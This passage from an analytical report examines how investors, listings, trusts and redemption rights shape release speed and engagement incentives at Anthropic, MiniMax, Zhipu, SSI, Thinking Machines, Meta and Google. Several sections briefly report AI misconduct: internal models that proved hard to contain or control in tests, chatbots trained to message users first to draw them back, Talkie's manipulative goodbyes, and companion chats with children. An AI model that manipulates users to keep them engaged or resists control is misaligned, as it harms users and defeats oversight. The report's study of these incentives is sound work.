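| February 2026 | $380bn | 9 months | 4.6 times | About 4.0 times |
| May 2026 | $965bn | Under 6 months | 1.8 times | About 1.7 times |

The last column is an estimate. Anthropic sold $30bn of stock in February, so earlier shareholders kept about 92% of their percentage stake. They kept about 93% of what remained after the $65bn round in May, and about 92% after the listing and a private share sale alongside it. For an investor from September 2025, this gives:

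9.6 × 0.92 × 0.93 × 0.92 = 7.6

The real figure is somewhat lower because Anthropic also issued shares to staff and partners, but the gains are still large enough to matter to the biggest venture funds. The $10bn fund described earlier needed $21bn from its best company, and a 2% stake in Anthropic was worth $35bn at the first day's close.

Investors had received almost none of this in cash. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the main offering, for about $2bn. The remaining gains depend on the share price when investors can sell, and that price has moved a lot. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day and $88.91 on the second. Forlini reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above the $83 offer price, which implies a price of around $120.

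A fund's ten-year life probably had little to do with the timing. Anthropic began in 2021, so a fund that started that year would have until 2031, or 2033 with the usual extensions. According to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), people known for their concern about existential risk from AI led Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124m round in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led the $580m round in April 2022, when a typical second round was $23m.

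Spark Capital led the next round in May 2023, three and a half years before the listing. Weiss cites industry data showing that American startups usually took five to eight years to go from their first venture money to a listing. Spark could therefore exit unusually early. Only a fund already well into its life when it invested would have been short of time.

General partners may have wanted a listing anyway, so that they could return cash and raise their next funds. But about 98% of the shares in the main offering came from the company, not its investors. A listing arranged mainly to repay venture funds would probably have let them sell more. Zinner estimates that Anthropic received about $117bn after fees, including proceeds from the private sale and extra shares.

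Anthropic's own need for money is a better explanation, though the need wasn't urgent. Mowshowitz calculates that the company still had $131bn of the $141bn it had raised, and that it took in $3.9bn more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It reported a loss of about $80bn because notes that could convert into shares gained value as its share price rose, and an accounting rule required it to record the increase as a loss. But its computing commitments of about $900bn gave it reason to raise money while investors were eager.

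### Business customers instead of advertisers

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay for what they use. Alfred Lin of Sequoia, one of its venture investors, explained the appeal in terms of complicated office work, saying in MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* that Claude was learning "how businesses actually operate". An investor with that view has little reason to care how long people spend chatting.

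Anthropic has also refused to put ads in Claude. In *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, it argued that ads would give it an incentive to get people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT the same month.

This probably weakens the incentive to seek engagement, especially while heavy users take up computing power that Anthropic could sell to businesses. But Anthropic still gains when subscribers find Claude hard to give up, and its ban on advertising is only company policy. The founders could support changing the ban if growth slowed, and Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it reconsidered.

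Billing by use creates a different problem, because a customer may pay nearly twice as much if Claude writes twice as much text as a task needs. But businesses compare prices, and a company short of computing power gains little from wasting it. The greater danger for Anthropic is losing customers to a better model.

Its results for the third quarter of 2026 show how quickly that can affect sales. Revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8bn, which Mowshowitz calls "not good growth". This implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6bn. Revenue for the first half was $16.3bn, which leaves about $4.7bn for the first quarter, so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150% to 45%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to several Claude models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

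If a rival released a better model and Anthropic lost 10% of its sales until it responded, each extra month of testing before it released its own new model would cost it $560m in sales, based on the third quarter's average of $5.6bn a month. The 10% is invented, but Anthropic has to take such losses seriously because its customers can leave with little notice. Regardless of who owns its shares, Anthropic has less reason than OpenAI to keep people talking to its models and at least as much reason to release its best models quickly.

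### From holding Claude back to dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic once delayed a release to its considerable disadvantage. It had trained a version of Claude by spring 2022 but used it for safety research and didn't offer Claude to the public until March 2023. By then, according to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and won the audience that Claude might have had.

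Anthropic delayed releasing Claude while it depended on investors who worried about AI risk, which fits the idea that the source of a lab's funding affects its release decisions. But Spark's round closed two months after the release, so that money can't explain why the delay ended. Competition is the more likely reason, since releasing Claude would no longer speed up other labs as much.

Later in 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously paused work on a model that it might classify as dangerous, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter quote. It now said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

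Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time magazine that a pause by Anthropic alone wouldn't help anyone while its competitors raced ahead. If one careful company stops, less careful ones may build the same technology anyway and gain more influence over how the world uses it. This argument is reasonable, but every lab can make it about the others, and if they all do, none will stop first.

Anthropic made the decision twelve days after raising $30bn, so it didn't need the change to get that money. It raised another $65bn three months later, and investors might have been less willing to invest if the company could halt its main product on its own. No public evidence shows that investors asked for the change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had acknowledged that month that the company was under "incredible commercial pressure", according to a Business Insider report that Weiss cites.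 The trust didn't have its majority of directors until 14 April, after the decision.

The October prospectus makes a unilateral slowdown look even less likely. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would take other steps to slow frontier AI only if the rest of the industry did too. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

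Companies have a reason to sound conventional in a prospectus, so the tone of Anthropic's may be a poor guide to what the company would do in an emergency. Anthropic does warn in it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But by telling shareholders that it must automate AI research to survive, the company makes it harder for managers to justify slowing that work later.

On 18 November, the day before trading began, critics published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the statement, also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea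 Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they may not have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead. Few of them could know how Anthropic makes decisions internally, but the central accusation doesn't depend on inside knowledge, because the company's prospectus describes both the danger and the plan to automate AI research.

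Anthropic has continued to restrict some models. In April 2026, it announced that it wouldn't make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected companies and other organizations so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic gave up potential sales, though perhaps fewer than it seems, since it was already short of computing power for its existing customers. The decision suggests that the company will still limit access to a model when it can identify a specific danger and a way to reduce it.

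Some employees now doubt that this is enough. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both labs no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the report, both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

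Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. Evidently, neither lab sells everything it builds as soon as it can. But an unreleased model can help a lab develop the next one, so withholding it from customers doesn't necessarily slow the race.

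The report relies on insiders' accounts and doesn't show how widespread these fears are, but they appear at both companies. OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, while Anthropic's trust can only choose directors. If staff at both have similar worries, the cause is more likely to be something the labs share, such as competition or the difficulty of controlling the models.

### Can a trust or public benefit status resist investors?

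Anthropic, like OpenAI since 2025, is a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this status gives the board legal room to consider the wider effects of releasing an AI system. The company added the trust because it didn't think this legal room was enough.

Legal scholars mostly agree that public benefit status does little by itself. Weiss argues that directors of ordinary Delaware companies can already put safety first if they can plausibly connect it to long-term profit, and courts rarely second-guess them. Fried and Reiter note that the law gives members of the public no right to enforce the stated purpose. The status therefore protects directors who want to be cautious but doesn't force others to be.

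Whether the trust can do more depends partly on how badly the company needs money. Weiss imagines a startup that is short of cash and whose controlling directors care only about what is good for society. A safety feature would add 10 points to its product's social value. An investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the startup, unless the directors release the product immediately without the feature.

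| Social value without the feature | Social value with it | Directors' choice without the threat | Directors' choice under the threat | Social loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release: 0 | No release: 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature: 5 | No release, and the company closes: 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature: 15 | Release without it: 5 | 10 |

The threat does the most damage in the last case, when the product is already useful. Even well-meaning, resolute directors who hold a majority on the board give in, because they reason that an imperfect product is better for society than none.

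This argument is strong for a young lab that needs another round soon, but it applies less to Anthropic after the listing. The $131bn that Mowshowitz counted and the $117bn from the listing add up to about $248bn, enough to cover the $70.7bn in commitments due over the next year three and a half times, even without revenue. No single investor could credibly threaten to shut it down. But its commitments run for many years, so the board still has to keep customers and, eventually, new investors interested.

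Weiss also questions whether outsiders would make better safety decisions than a lab's founders, who know much more about its technology. And he thinks unusual structures may scare away the investors and talented employees that a startup needs. Anthropic's record listing is a counterexample to the second point, though most startups aren't growing as fast. Investors have also grown used to having few votes. Among the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites.

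Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite problem, that people who have power over investors and answer to no one may go too far. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales in Israel and the territories Israel controls by not renewing a licence there.

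Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than $20bn in market value within months, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, so the board brought about the outcome it had wanted to prevent. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman.

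Two cases are too few to show how such boards usually behave, and a company's share price can fall for several reasons. But both boards had legal authority and lost because they needed something that someone else controlled, which was the parent company's business at Ben & Jerry's and the staff at OpenAI.

Before its listing, Anthropic had a safeguard against this. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, called this a failsafe and said that the required majority would grow over time. Anthropic didn't disclose the size of the majority. Jesse Fried told Gioino that this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because trustees who feared removal would limit how far they pushed the company.

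Others saw the same provision as a reason to doubt the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, warned that shareholders might be able to overrule or abolish it. Another post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found stronger protection in the company's charter, which barred Anthropic from taking away the trust's powers while its special stock existed. Both readings could be right, since the charter limited the company's actions and the failsafe concerned shareholders' power over the trust.

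The founders' Class F share has since changed who could win such a fight. Outside shareholders have at most 49.9% of general votes, so they can't pass anything the founders oppose. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and lower the value of its employees' shares. In June 2026, before the founders had this share, the risk was that Wall Street would remove a cautious trust. Now founders who want to move faster, and employees who agree with them, are more likely than Wall Street to overrule the trust.

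That risk may be smaller under the present founders, who started the company because they were concerned about AI safety and have pledged most of their wealth to charity. Who the trustees are will matter more once most founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed. The trust would then still choose four directors, and ordinary shareholders would choose three.

One of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research group. The four serving in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz considers them well suited to overseeing a company but not to judging AI safety. They could probably recognize a board that was neglecting its duties. It is less clear that they could tell whether a particular model was too dangerous to release, especially if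 the company's managers told them it was safe.

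## MiniMax and Zhipu, whose investors held redeemable shares

Investors in two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, gave up their redemption rights when the companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Such rights can let investors demand their money back if a company hasn't listed or sold itself by an agreed date. They are potentially stronger than the right Anthropic's venture investors lost when it listed, which was a say over one board seat.

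MiniMax runs consumer apps, including the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, sells models mainly to companies and public bodies. If redemption rights strongly influenced what a lab builds, the two companies' products should be more alike.

### The debt in MiniMax's accounts

MiniMax raised about $1.56bn in seven private rounds between December 2021 and August 2025. Its investors included the venture firm IDG Capital and three technology companies. Before the listing, Alibaba owned about 15% of MiniMax, the games company miHoYo about 7% and Tencent about 3%. All of these investors had redemption rights, so such rights aren't limited to funds with a ten-year life.

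MiniMax's *Accountants' Report on Historical Financial Information* lists the redeemable shares as a liability of its Cayman Islands parent company. The note on the shares gives no trigger, date, price or interest rate for redemption, so MiniMax could have been months or years away from having to pay. Current liabilities are usually debts due within a year, but MiniMax classified the shares as current because investors could convert them into ordinary shares at any time.

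| Date | Liability for redeemable shares | Cash | Short-term deposits and investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | $145m | $5m | $66m |
| End of 2023 | $629m | $206m | $108m |
| End of 2024 | $1,582m | $289m | $469m |
| September 2025 | $2,321m | $363m | $644m |

The liability was at least twice MiniMax's cash and short-term investments on every date. But it was an estimate of the shares' value, not the amount investors could redeem them for. As with Anthropic's convertible notes, increases in that value counted as losses, and they made up $313m of MiniMax's $512m loss in the first nine months of 2025. If investors could reclaim only what they had paid, MiniMax would have owed them $1.56bn, about one and a half times its cash and short-term investments.

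### What investors gain from a right the company can't pay for

An investor who redeems shares in a Cayman company becomes an unsecured creditor and ranks behind other creditors, according to Maples' *Cayman Preference Shares Financing and Redemption Rights* (2024). The investor can start legal proceedings, though venture contracts commonly send such disputes to arbitration. An investor who wins may still not get paid if the company is insolvent.

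An invented example shows why the right can still matter. An investor pays $100m for 20% of a company and can redeem the shares after five years for the purchase price plus 8% a year, or $147m. When the date arrives, the company has $60m in cash and no other debts. Redemption would get the investor $60m and probably destroy the company. The investor does better from a listing at any valuation V that satisfies:

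0.2 × V > 60

The investor should accept a listing at any valuation above $300m, such as $350m, even if the founders expect the company to be worth $700m in another year. Founders who want to wait need the investor to extend the deadline, and the investor can ask for more shares in return. The redemption right gives investors influence over when a company lists, though not directly over what it sells.

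Redemption rights are generally thought to be much more common in Chinese venture contracts than in American ones. The cases of MiniMax and Zhipu can't show how large the difference is or how often investors enforce the rights. MiniMax's accounts record no redemptions between January 2022 and September 2025. It did buy back a small convertible bond in May 2025, a year after issuing it, paying holders 105m yuan for the 100m they had lent.

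### How the rights ended

MiniMax and its investors signed an agreement on 23 June 2025 that suspended the redemption rights just before the company first filed to list. All the investors' special rights would end on the day of the listing, when their preferred shares became ordinary shares. Suspending the redemption rights before the filing, rather than cancelling them, suggests that investors could have reclaimed them if the listing had failed.

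MiniMax's directors relied on this arrangement when they judged that the company could keep operating for another year. They expected to pay nothing on the redeemable shares because the listing would cancel the debt.

Investors had little reason to ask for their money back by then. MiniMax offered its shares at up to HK$165, or about $21, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026). At that price, investors in the first round had made about 12.5 times their money, and those who bought in August 2025 had made 40% in five months. The right to redeem mainly protected them against a failed listing.

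MiniMax's operations used $209m in the first nine months of 2025. At that rate, its $1.0bn of cash would have lasted more than three and a half years. Investors could not have forced a listing by voting for one, because the founders had about four-fifths of the votes on most matters. Each of the founders' main shares carried ten votes.

Zhipu appears to have had a similar debt. On 30 June 2025, its liabilities of $1.6bn exceeded its assets of $704m by about $850m. It had lost about $860m since the start of 2022 but raised about $1.15bn before listing. Even allowing for money that arrived after June, its assets would have exceeded its liabilities if the investors' money had counted as equity. The shortfall is about what you would expect if nearly all of that money counted as debt because investors could ask for it back. These totals don't separate the redeemable shares from Zhipu's other debts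 or include a redemption date or price.

### What raised MiniMax's valuation

MiniMax's funding rounds may have influenced its products more than the redemption rights did. When it applied to list, it explained why investors had paid more each time:

| Agreed | Valuation, including new money | Main reasons MiniMax gave for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | $200m | First round |
| March 2022 | $550m | Expected launch of its first text model |
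| May 2023 | $1.16bn | First business customer for its models, and a new text model |
| July 2023 | $1.6bn | Launch of Talkie |
| March 2024 | $2.55bn | Launch of Xingye, a second companion app, and new speech and text models |
| December 2024 | $3.12bn | Video and music products, and more than 10 million monthly users |
| August 2025 | $4.24bn | New reasoning, video and speech models, and an agent app |
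| January 2026 listing | Up to about $6.5bn | Revenue growth in 2025 |

Most of the reasons given for the rises in valuation are product launches, and revenue growth is cited only at the listing. Between May and July 2023, MiniMax's pre-money valuation rose to $1.55bn, 34% above its post-money valuation in the previous round. MiniMax attributed this mainly to Talkie, which it had launched in June.

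The rounds came about seven months apart on average, roughly half the usual gap for AI startups. MiniMax's explanations are unusually direct evidence that fundraising rewards quick releases.

These explanations are still the company's own account, written after the event. Investors were enthusiastic about almost any AI company in the months after ChatGPT appeared, so Talkie may have mattered less than MiniMax said. The explanations also don't show that MiniMax released any product before it was ready.

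### Similar rights, different products

The two labs' figures before their listings show how differently they made money:

| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Users or customers | Over 10 million monthly users by April 2024 | Over 8,000 institutional customers by June 2025 |
| Revenue, 2024 | $31m | $43m |
| Revenue left after direct costs, 2024 | 12% | 56% |
| Loss, 2024 | $465m | $408m |
| Revenue in 2025 before listing | $53m in nine months | $26m in six months |
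| Loss in 2025 before listing | $512m in nine months | $325m in six months |

To win users, MiniMax spent $87m on selling and distribution in 2024, or $2.85 for every dollar of revenue. In the first nine months of 2025 it spent $39m, or 74 cents for every dollar of revenue, while revenue almost tripled from the same months of 2024. The company had evidently begun to put more weight on revenue before it approached public shareholders, as OpenAI did a year later.

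Talkie was also one of the worst performers in the study of manipulative goodbyes described earlier, but nothing in MiniMax's accounts connects the app's replies to investors.

One investor, Liu Wei, did have both a board seat and experience selling entertainment built around fictional characters. He co-founded miHoYo, which makes the game *Genshin Impact*, and joined MiniMax's board in April 2023, two months before Talkie's launch. Liu may have encouraged MiniMax to develop this kind of product, but the company was working on it before he became a director. It had released an experimental chatbot for emotional conversation in October 2022, and about 100,000 people were using it by the end of that year.

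The founders' backgrounds and choice of market seem to explain more. Zhipu grew out of academic research and sold mainly in China, where businesses and public bodies spent 4.7bn yuan on large language models in 2024 and individuals spent 0.6bn yuan (about $80m). A Chinese lab that wanted a large consumer business had good reason to look abroad, and MiniMax ran some of its consumer apps through a company in Singapore.

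Zhipu's investors included Meituan and Ant Group, which both run large consumer services, yet Zhipu didn't become a consumer company. Labs whose investors run such services and hold redemption rights can therefore build very different products. The terms could have differed between MiniMax and Zhipu, which weakens the comparison.

Zhipu also had large losses, even though it sells to organizations. Its loss in the first half of 2025 was about 12 times its revenue, compared with nearly 10 times for MiniMax over nine months. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) attributes Zhipu's loss to the cost of development, especially computing.

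### Why both companies listed in the same week

Zhipu began trading on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax on 9 January. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* notes that MiniMax listed just over four years after its founding, while Zhipu was about six years old. Redemption deadlines usually depend on when a company raised money, so companies of such different ages would probably not face the same deadline. Their listing a day apart points to shared causes.

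Market conditions were one such cause, since an unprofitable company has good reason to list while investors are eager, whatever its contracts require. *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale* describes a surge of technology listings in Hong Kong at the time. The exchange also had special rules for technology companies that couldn't meet its ordinary financial tests, and both labs used them.

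According to a January 2026 commentary carried by the financial data site Stockopedia, tension between China and the United States had reduced venture funding, so both companies were listing "unusually early" while in price wars with much richer competitors. If this is right, the shortage of venture funding pushed the labs to list at least as much as the terms of their existing funding did.

Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reports that Shanghai state funds invested $140m in Zhipu while the company was preparing to list. A city government may want a local AI industry more than a quick profit, but the investment alone doesn't show that officials influenced the date of the listing.

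Computing costs probably mattered to both companies, since each planned to spend about 70% of its listing proceeds on developing models. Those costs explain Zhipu's timing better than MiniMax's, because MiniMax had spent only about 30% of the money it had raised privately. MiniMax may plausibly have listed when it did to remove a $2.3bn liability while share prices were high, but it's impossible to tell how urgent that was without the redemption date.

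### After the listings

MiniMax's shares reached HK$821 by 3 March 2026 (Tan, 2026, *MiniMax Group (100 HK)*), about five times the highest price in its offer. Its large professional investors were expected to keep at least half their holdings for six months, which left much of this gain unrealised. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows an adjusted loss of $251m for the year. At the end of December, nine days before the listing, the company had current liabilities of $3.7bn against current assets of $1.0bn.

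Zhipu released its GLM-5 model in February and soon had more demand than it could serve. Users complained, its shares fell 23% in late February, and the company restricted new sign-ups.

Zhipu's shares recovered, and by June they had risen to more than ten times the listing price, valuing the company at $83bn, according to Wu and Singh's *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*. Zhipu also sold new shares in Hong Kong for about HK$31.4bn ($4bn), according to Conventus Law. That was seven times what it had raised in January, and it set aside about 55% of the new money for research and development.

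In June, Zhipu announced plans for a second listing, in Shanghai, subject to approval by shareholders and regulators. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) links the plan to the high costs of computing and model development. The company was trying to raise far more than it had when its early investors could still ask for their money back.

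## Labs with venture money but no mass product, and labs with mass products but no venture control

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) took money from Andreessen Horowitz, which had also backed Character.AI, and two years later it still had no product or revenue. Meta and Google have no venture investors, yet both have chased chatbot users and rushed to release AI products. These cases suggest that venture money is not the main cause of the pull toward engagement and speed.

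### Two labs that raised billions before selling much

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to GZERO Media, he said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the company would "not do anything else up until then". SSI promises on its website that its business model keeps its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sequoia Capital, which invested in 2024, repeats the company's line about "one goal and one product" on its site.

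When SSI launched, it didn't say publicly how investors would earn a return or whether it would cap their profits, according to Fortune (2024).

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She promised AI that customers could adapt to their own purposes, a more ordinary business plan than Sutskever's. But she raised $2bn at a $12bn valuation before the company had released anything, as 董 notes in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*.

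| Date | Lab | Money | Valuation | Public products at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | SSI | $1bn | $5bn | None |
| Early 2025 | SSI | $2bn | About $32bn | None |
| July 2025 | Thinking Machines | $2bn | $12bn | None |
| March 2026 | Thinking Machines | Undisclosed sum from Nvidia | Undisclosed | A tool for adapting models |
| July 2026 | SSI | Reportedly $5bn from Nvidia | Undisclosed | None |
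| November 2026 | Thinking Machines | Seeking $5bn | $40bn before the new money | The same tool, and its own model |

The total SSI has raised is uncertain. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at $7bn, with about $5bn from Nvidia. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites PitchBook data showing that SSI had already raised $7bn before Nvidia's investment. Sutskever gave a total of $3bn in November 2025. Adding Nvidia's reported $5bn would bring the total to $8bn by Sutskever's figure or $12bn by PitchBook's.

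Thinking Machines released Tinker, a service for adapting models with a customer's own data, in October 2025. Its first model, Inkling, followed in July 2026, 17 months after the company's launch. Inkling has open weights, so anyone can download and run it on their own machines. Constantin (2026) reports in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the company built the model for businesses to adapt and admitted it wasn't the best available.

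A company that runs Inkling on its own servers doesn't add to any count of daily users at Thinking Machines, so Murati's investors are funding a product whose use the lab can't fully measure. The lab has a reason to want more customers on Tinker, but that is very different from wanting people to chat for longer.

### Why a venture fund would pay for this

The power law of returns can make a lab without a product attractive. Suppose a fund buys SSI shares at a valuation of $32bn and thinks the company has a 5% chance of becoming worth $3tn and a 95% chance of failing completely. The average outcome is $150bn, or 4.7 times the price, slightly more than the 4.4-fold growth that the $500m fund described earlier needed across its whole portfolio. If later share sales halved the fund's stake, the chance of success would have to be about 9% to reach 4.4-fold growth.

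Now suppose SSI could launch a chatbot that guaranteed a valuation of at least $64bn but distracted its researchers, so that the chance of reaching $3tn fell to 2%. The average outcome would be:

0.02 × 3,000 + 0.98 × 64 = about $123bn

That is 3.8 times the price. The chatbot would double the fund's money in almost every case, but the fund should still prefer that SSI not build it. These probabilities are invented, and a fund that thought the chatbot would improve the odds would reach the opposite conclusion. But a need for enormous returns doesn't always favour a mass-market product.

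SSI's investors also didn't need user numbers to show a paper gain. Those who bought at $5bn could mark up their holdings about sixfold within a year, after allowing for the shares SSI sold in the second round. Globes reported that Meta offered to buy SSI in 2025 and SSI refused. A fund that urgently needed cash would probably have wanted the sale.

The refusal is consistent with strong founder control, but SSI hasn't published its voting terms. According to 2025 press reports, Murati's vote on the Thinking Machines board outweighs those of all the other directors combined, so investors can't order her to release anything.

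Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he wanted to stay out of the market because companies with products "have to participate in the rat race", which forces difficult trade-offs on them. Staying out also saves money, since other labs spend much of what they raise on answering customers' questions and need engineers and sales staff for their products. He argued that SSI's $3bn therefore bought more research than a comparison of total funding would suggest.

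Asked how SSI would make money, he replied that the answer "will reveal itself". He also said he might release something before superintelligence if the research took longer than he hoped, or if he decided that people needed to see powerful AI to understand it. Even under the original plan, he expected to release the system gradually.

Some investors may now be less patient than he is. By late August 2026, some were thought to be pressing SSI for progress toward a product, according to Globes. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested, said that SSI would launch its first language model within days. Even on that schedule, SSI would have offered nothing to the public for more than two years. Globes doesn't name the investors who were pressing, and it lists Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as investors alongside the venture firms.

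A lab that needs another round must show investors something new, but it doesn't always have to release it. Nvidia decided to invest in SSI after examining the lab's secret research, 智东西 reports. SSI said the money would increase its computing tenfold in a year because its research was now "worth scaling" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

Few founders could raise money this way. Sutskever and Murati had helped build OpenAI, and founders without that record would probably need users or revenue to attract the same investors. The two labs show that venture funds will sometimes fund a lab and wait for users or revenue, but not that they usually do.

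Nvidia's investment in these labs also makes them imperfect tests of venture money, because Nvidia can profit from selling them chips even if their shares do badly. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced in March that it would install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems and that Nvidia had made a "significant investment". *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that by September the lab was discussing a round of $5bn–$6bn, about half of it from Nvidia. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* named the venture firm Accel as the likely lead investor and put the round at $1bn or more.

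A third of Thinking Machines' team has left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. Rivals can pressure a lab by hiring its researchers even when its investors are content to wait, because researchers who doubt that their shares will rise can easily find another employer.

### Meta's chatbots and the people they were meant to keep

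Meta pays for AI mostly with money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. It spent about $72bn on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, less than the cash its business brought in, though it also borrowed heavily. Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 60% of the votes, so outside shareholders cannot outvote him. Meta's advertising business rewards engagement, and in October 2025 the company told shareholders that better AI recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% in a single quarter.

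Meta applied similar thinking to chatbots. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors were helping to train Meta chatbots to message people first and follow up on earlier conversations. The project's stated aims included bringing users back. Meta limited these messages to people who had recently sent the chatbot several messages.

The following month, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules, which Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing this after Reuters asked about them. It said they were mistakes that contradicted its policies.

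The rules alone don't prove that Meta wanted children to spend more time with its chatbots. But people familiar with internal meetings told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for introducing AI companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the companions boring. No similar account of an investor's behaviour at Character.AI has emerged. Meta later announced parental controls, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

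Meta has also had reason to make its chatbots appealing before they were especially capable. In April 2025 it submitted an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, to LM Arena, the public ranking that OpenAI also cared about. That version took second place, but Meta released a different version to the public. LM Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules.

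Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads and posts to show them. A long chat can therefore earn Meta money later on Instagram, even if the chatbot shows no ads. Character.AI had no comparable advertising business to cover the cost of its free users.

Meta's newer personal agent, Muse, may depend less on long conversations. An agent that does a task well may save its user time, but Meta would still benefit from people relying on it every day. Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026), but that figure doesn't show how many kept using it.

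### Google's late safety reports

Google also pays for AI mainly out of its existing business, and its founders hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. It was slow to release LaMDA before ChatGPT and moved quickly afterwards, which suggests that a competitor mattered more than any change in its finances. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar" and asked the company not to launch it. It also reported that the head of Google's AI governance team overruled a risk assessment that found Bard wasn't ready. She said she had added to the assessment and passed it to senior managers, who decided on a limited experimental launch.

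In late 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company needed to move faster and that "scaling Gemini on the consumer side" would be its biggest focus in 2025, according to CNBC. Venture investors could have set the same goal, though they do not control Google.

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a more detailed one at the end of April. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. But the public could already use the model, and without a report, outsiders couldn't check those tests when the information would have been most useful.

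That August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies there had agreed to publish information about their models' risks and explain how outsiders were involved in testing. Google told Time that it was keeping its commitments and had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK's AI Security Institute, though only after the release.

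Google may have done everything it said it did, even though its report was late. The case still resembles OpenAI's shortened tests, which people blamed on pressure from rivals such as Google. Each company could reasonably blame competitive pressure from the other.

### xAI, with outside investors and a controlling founder

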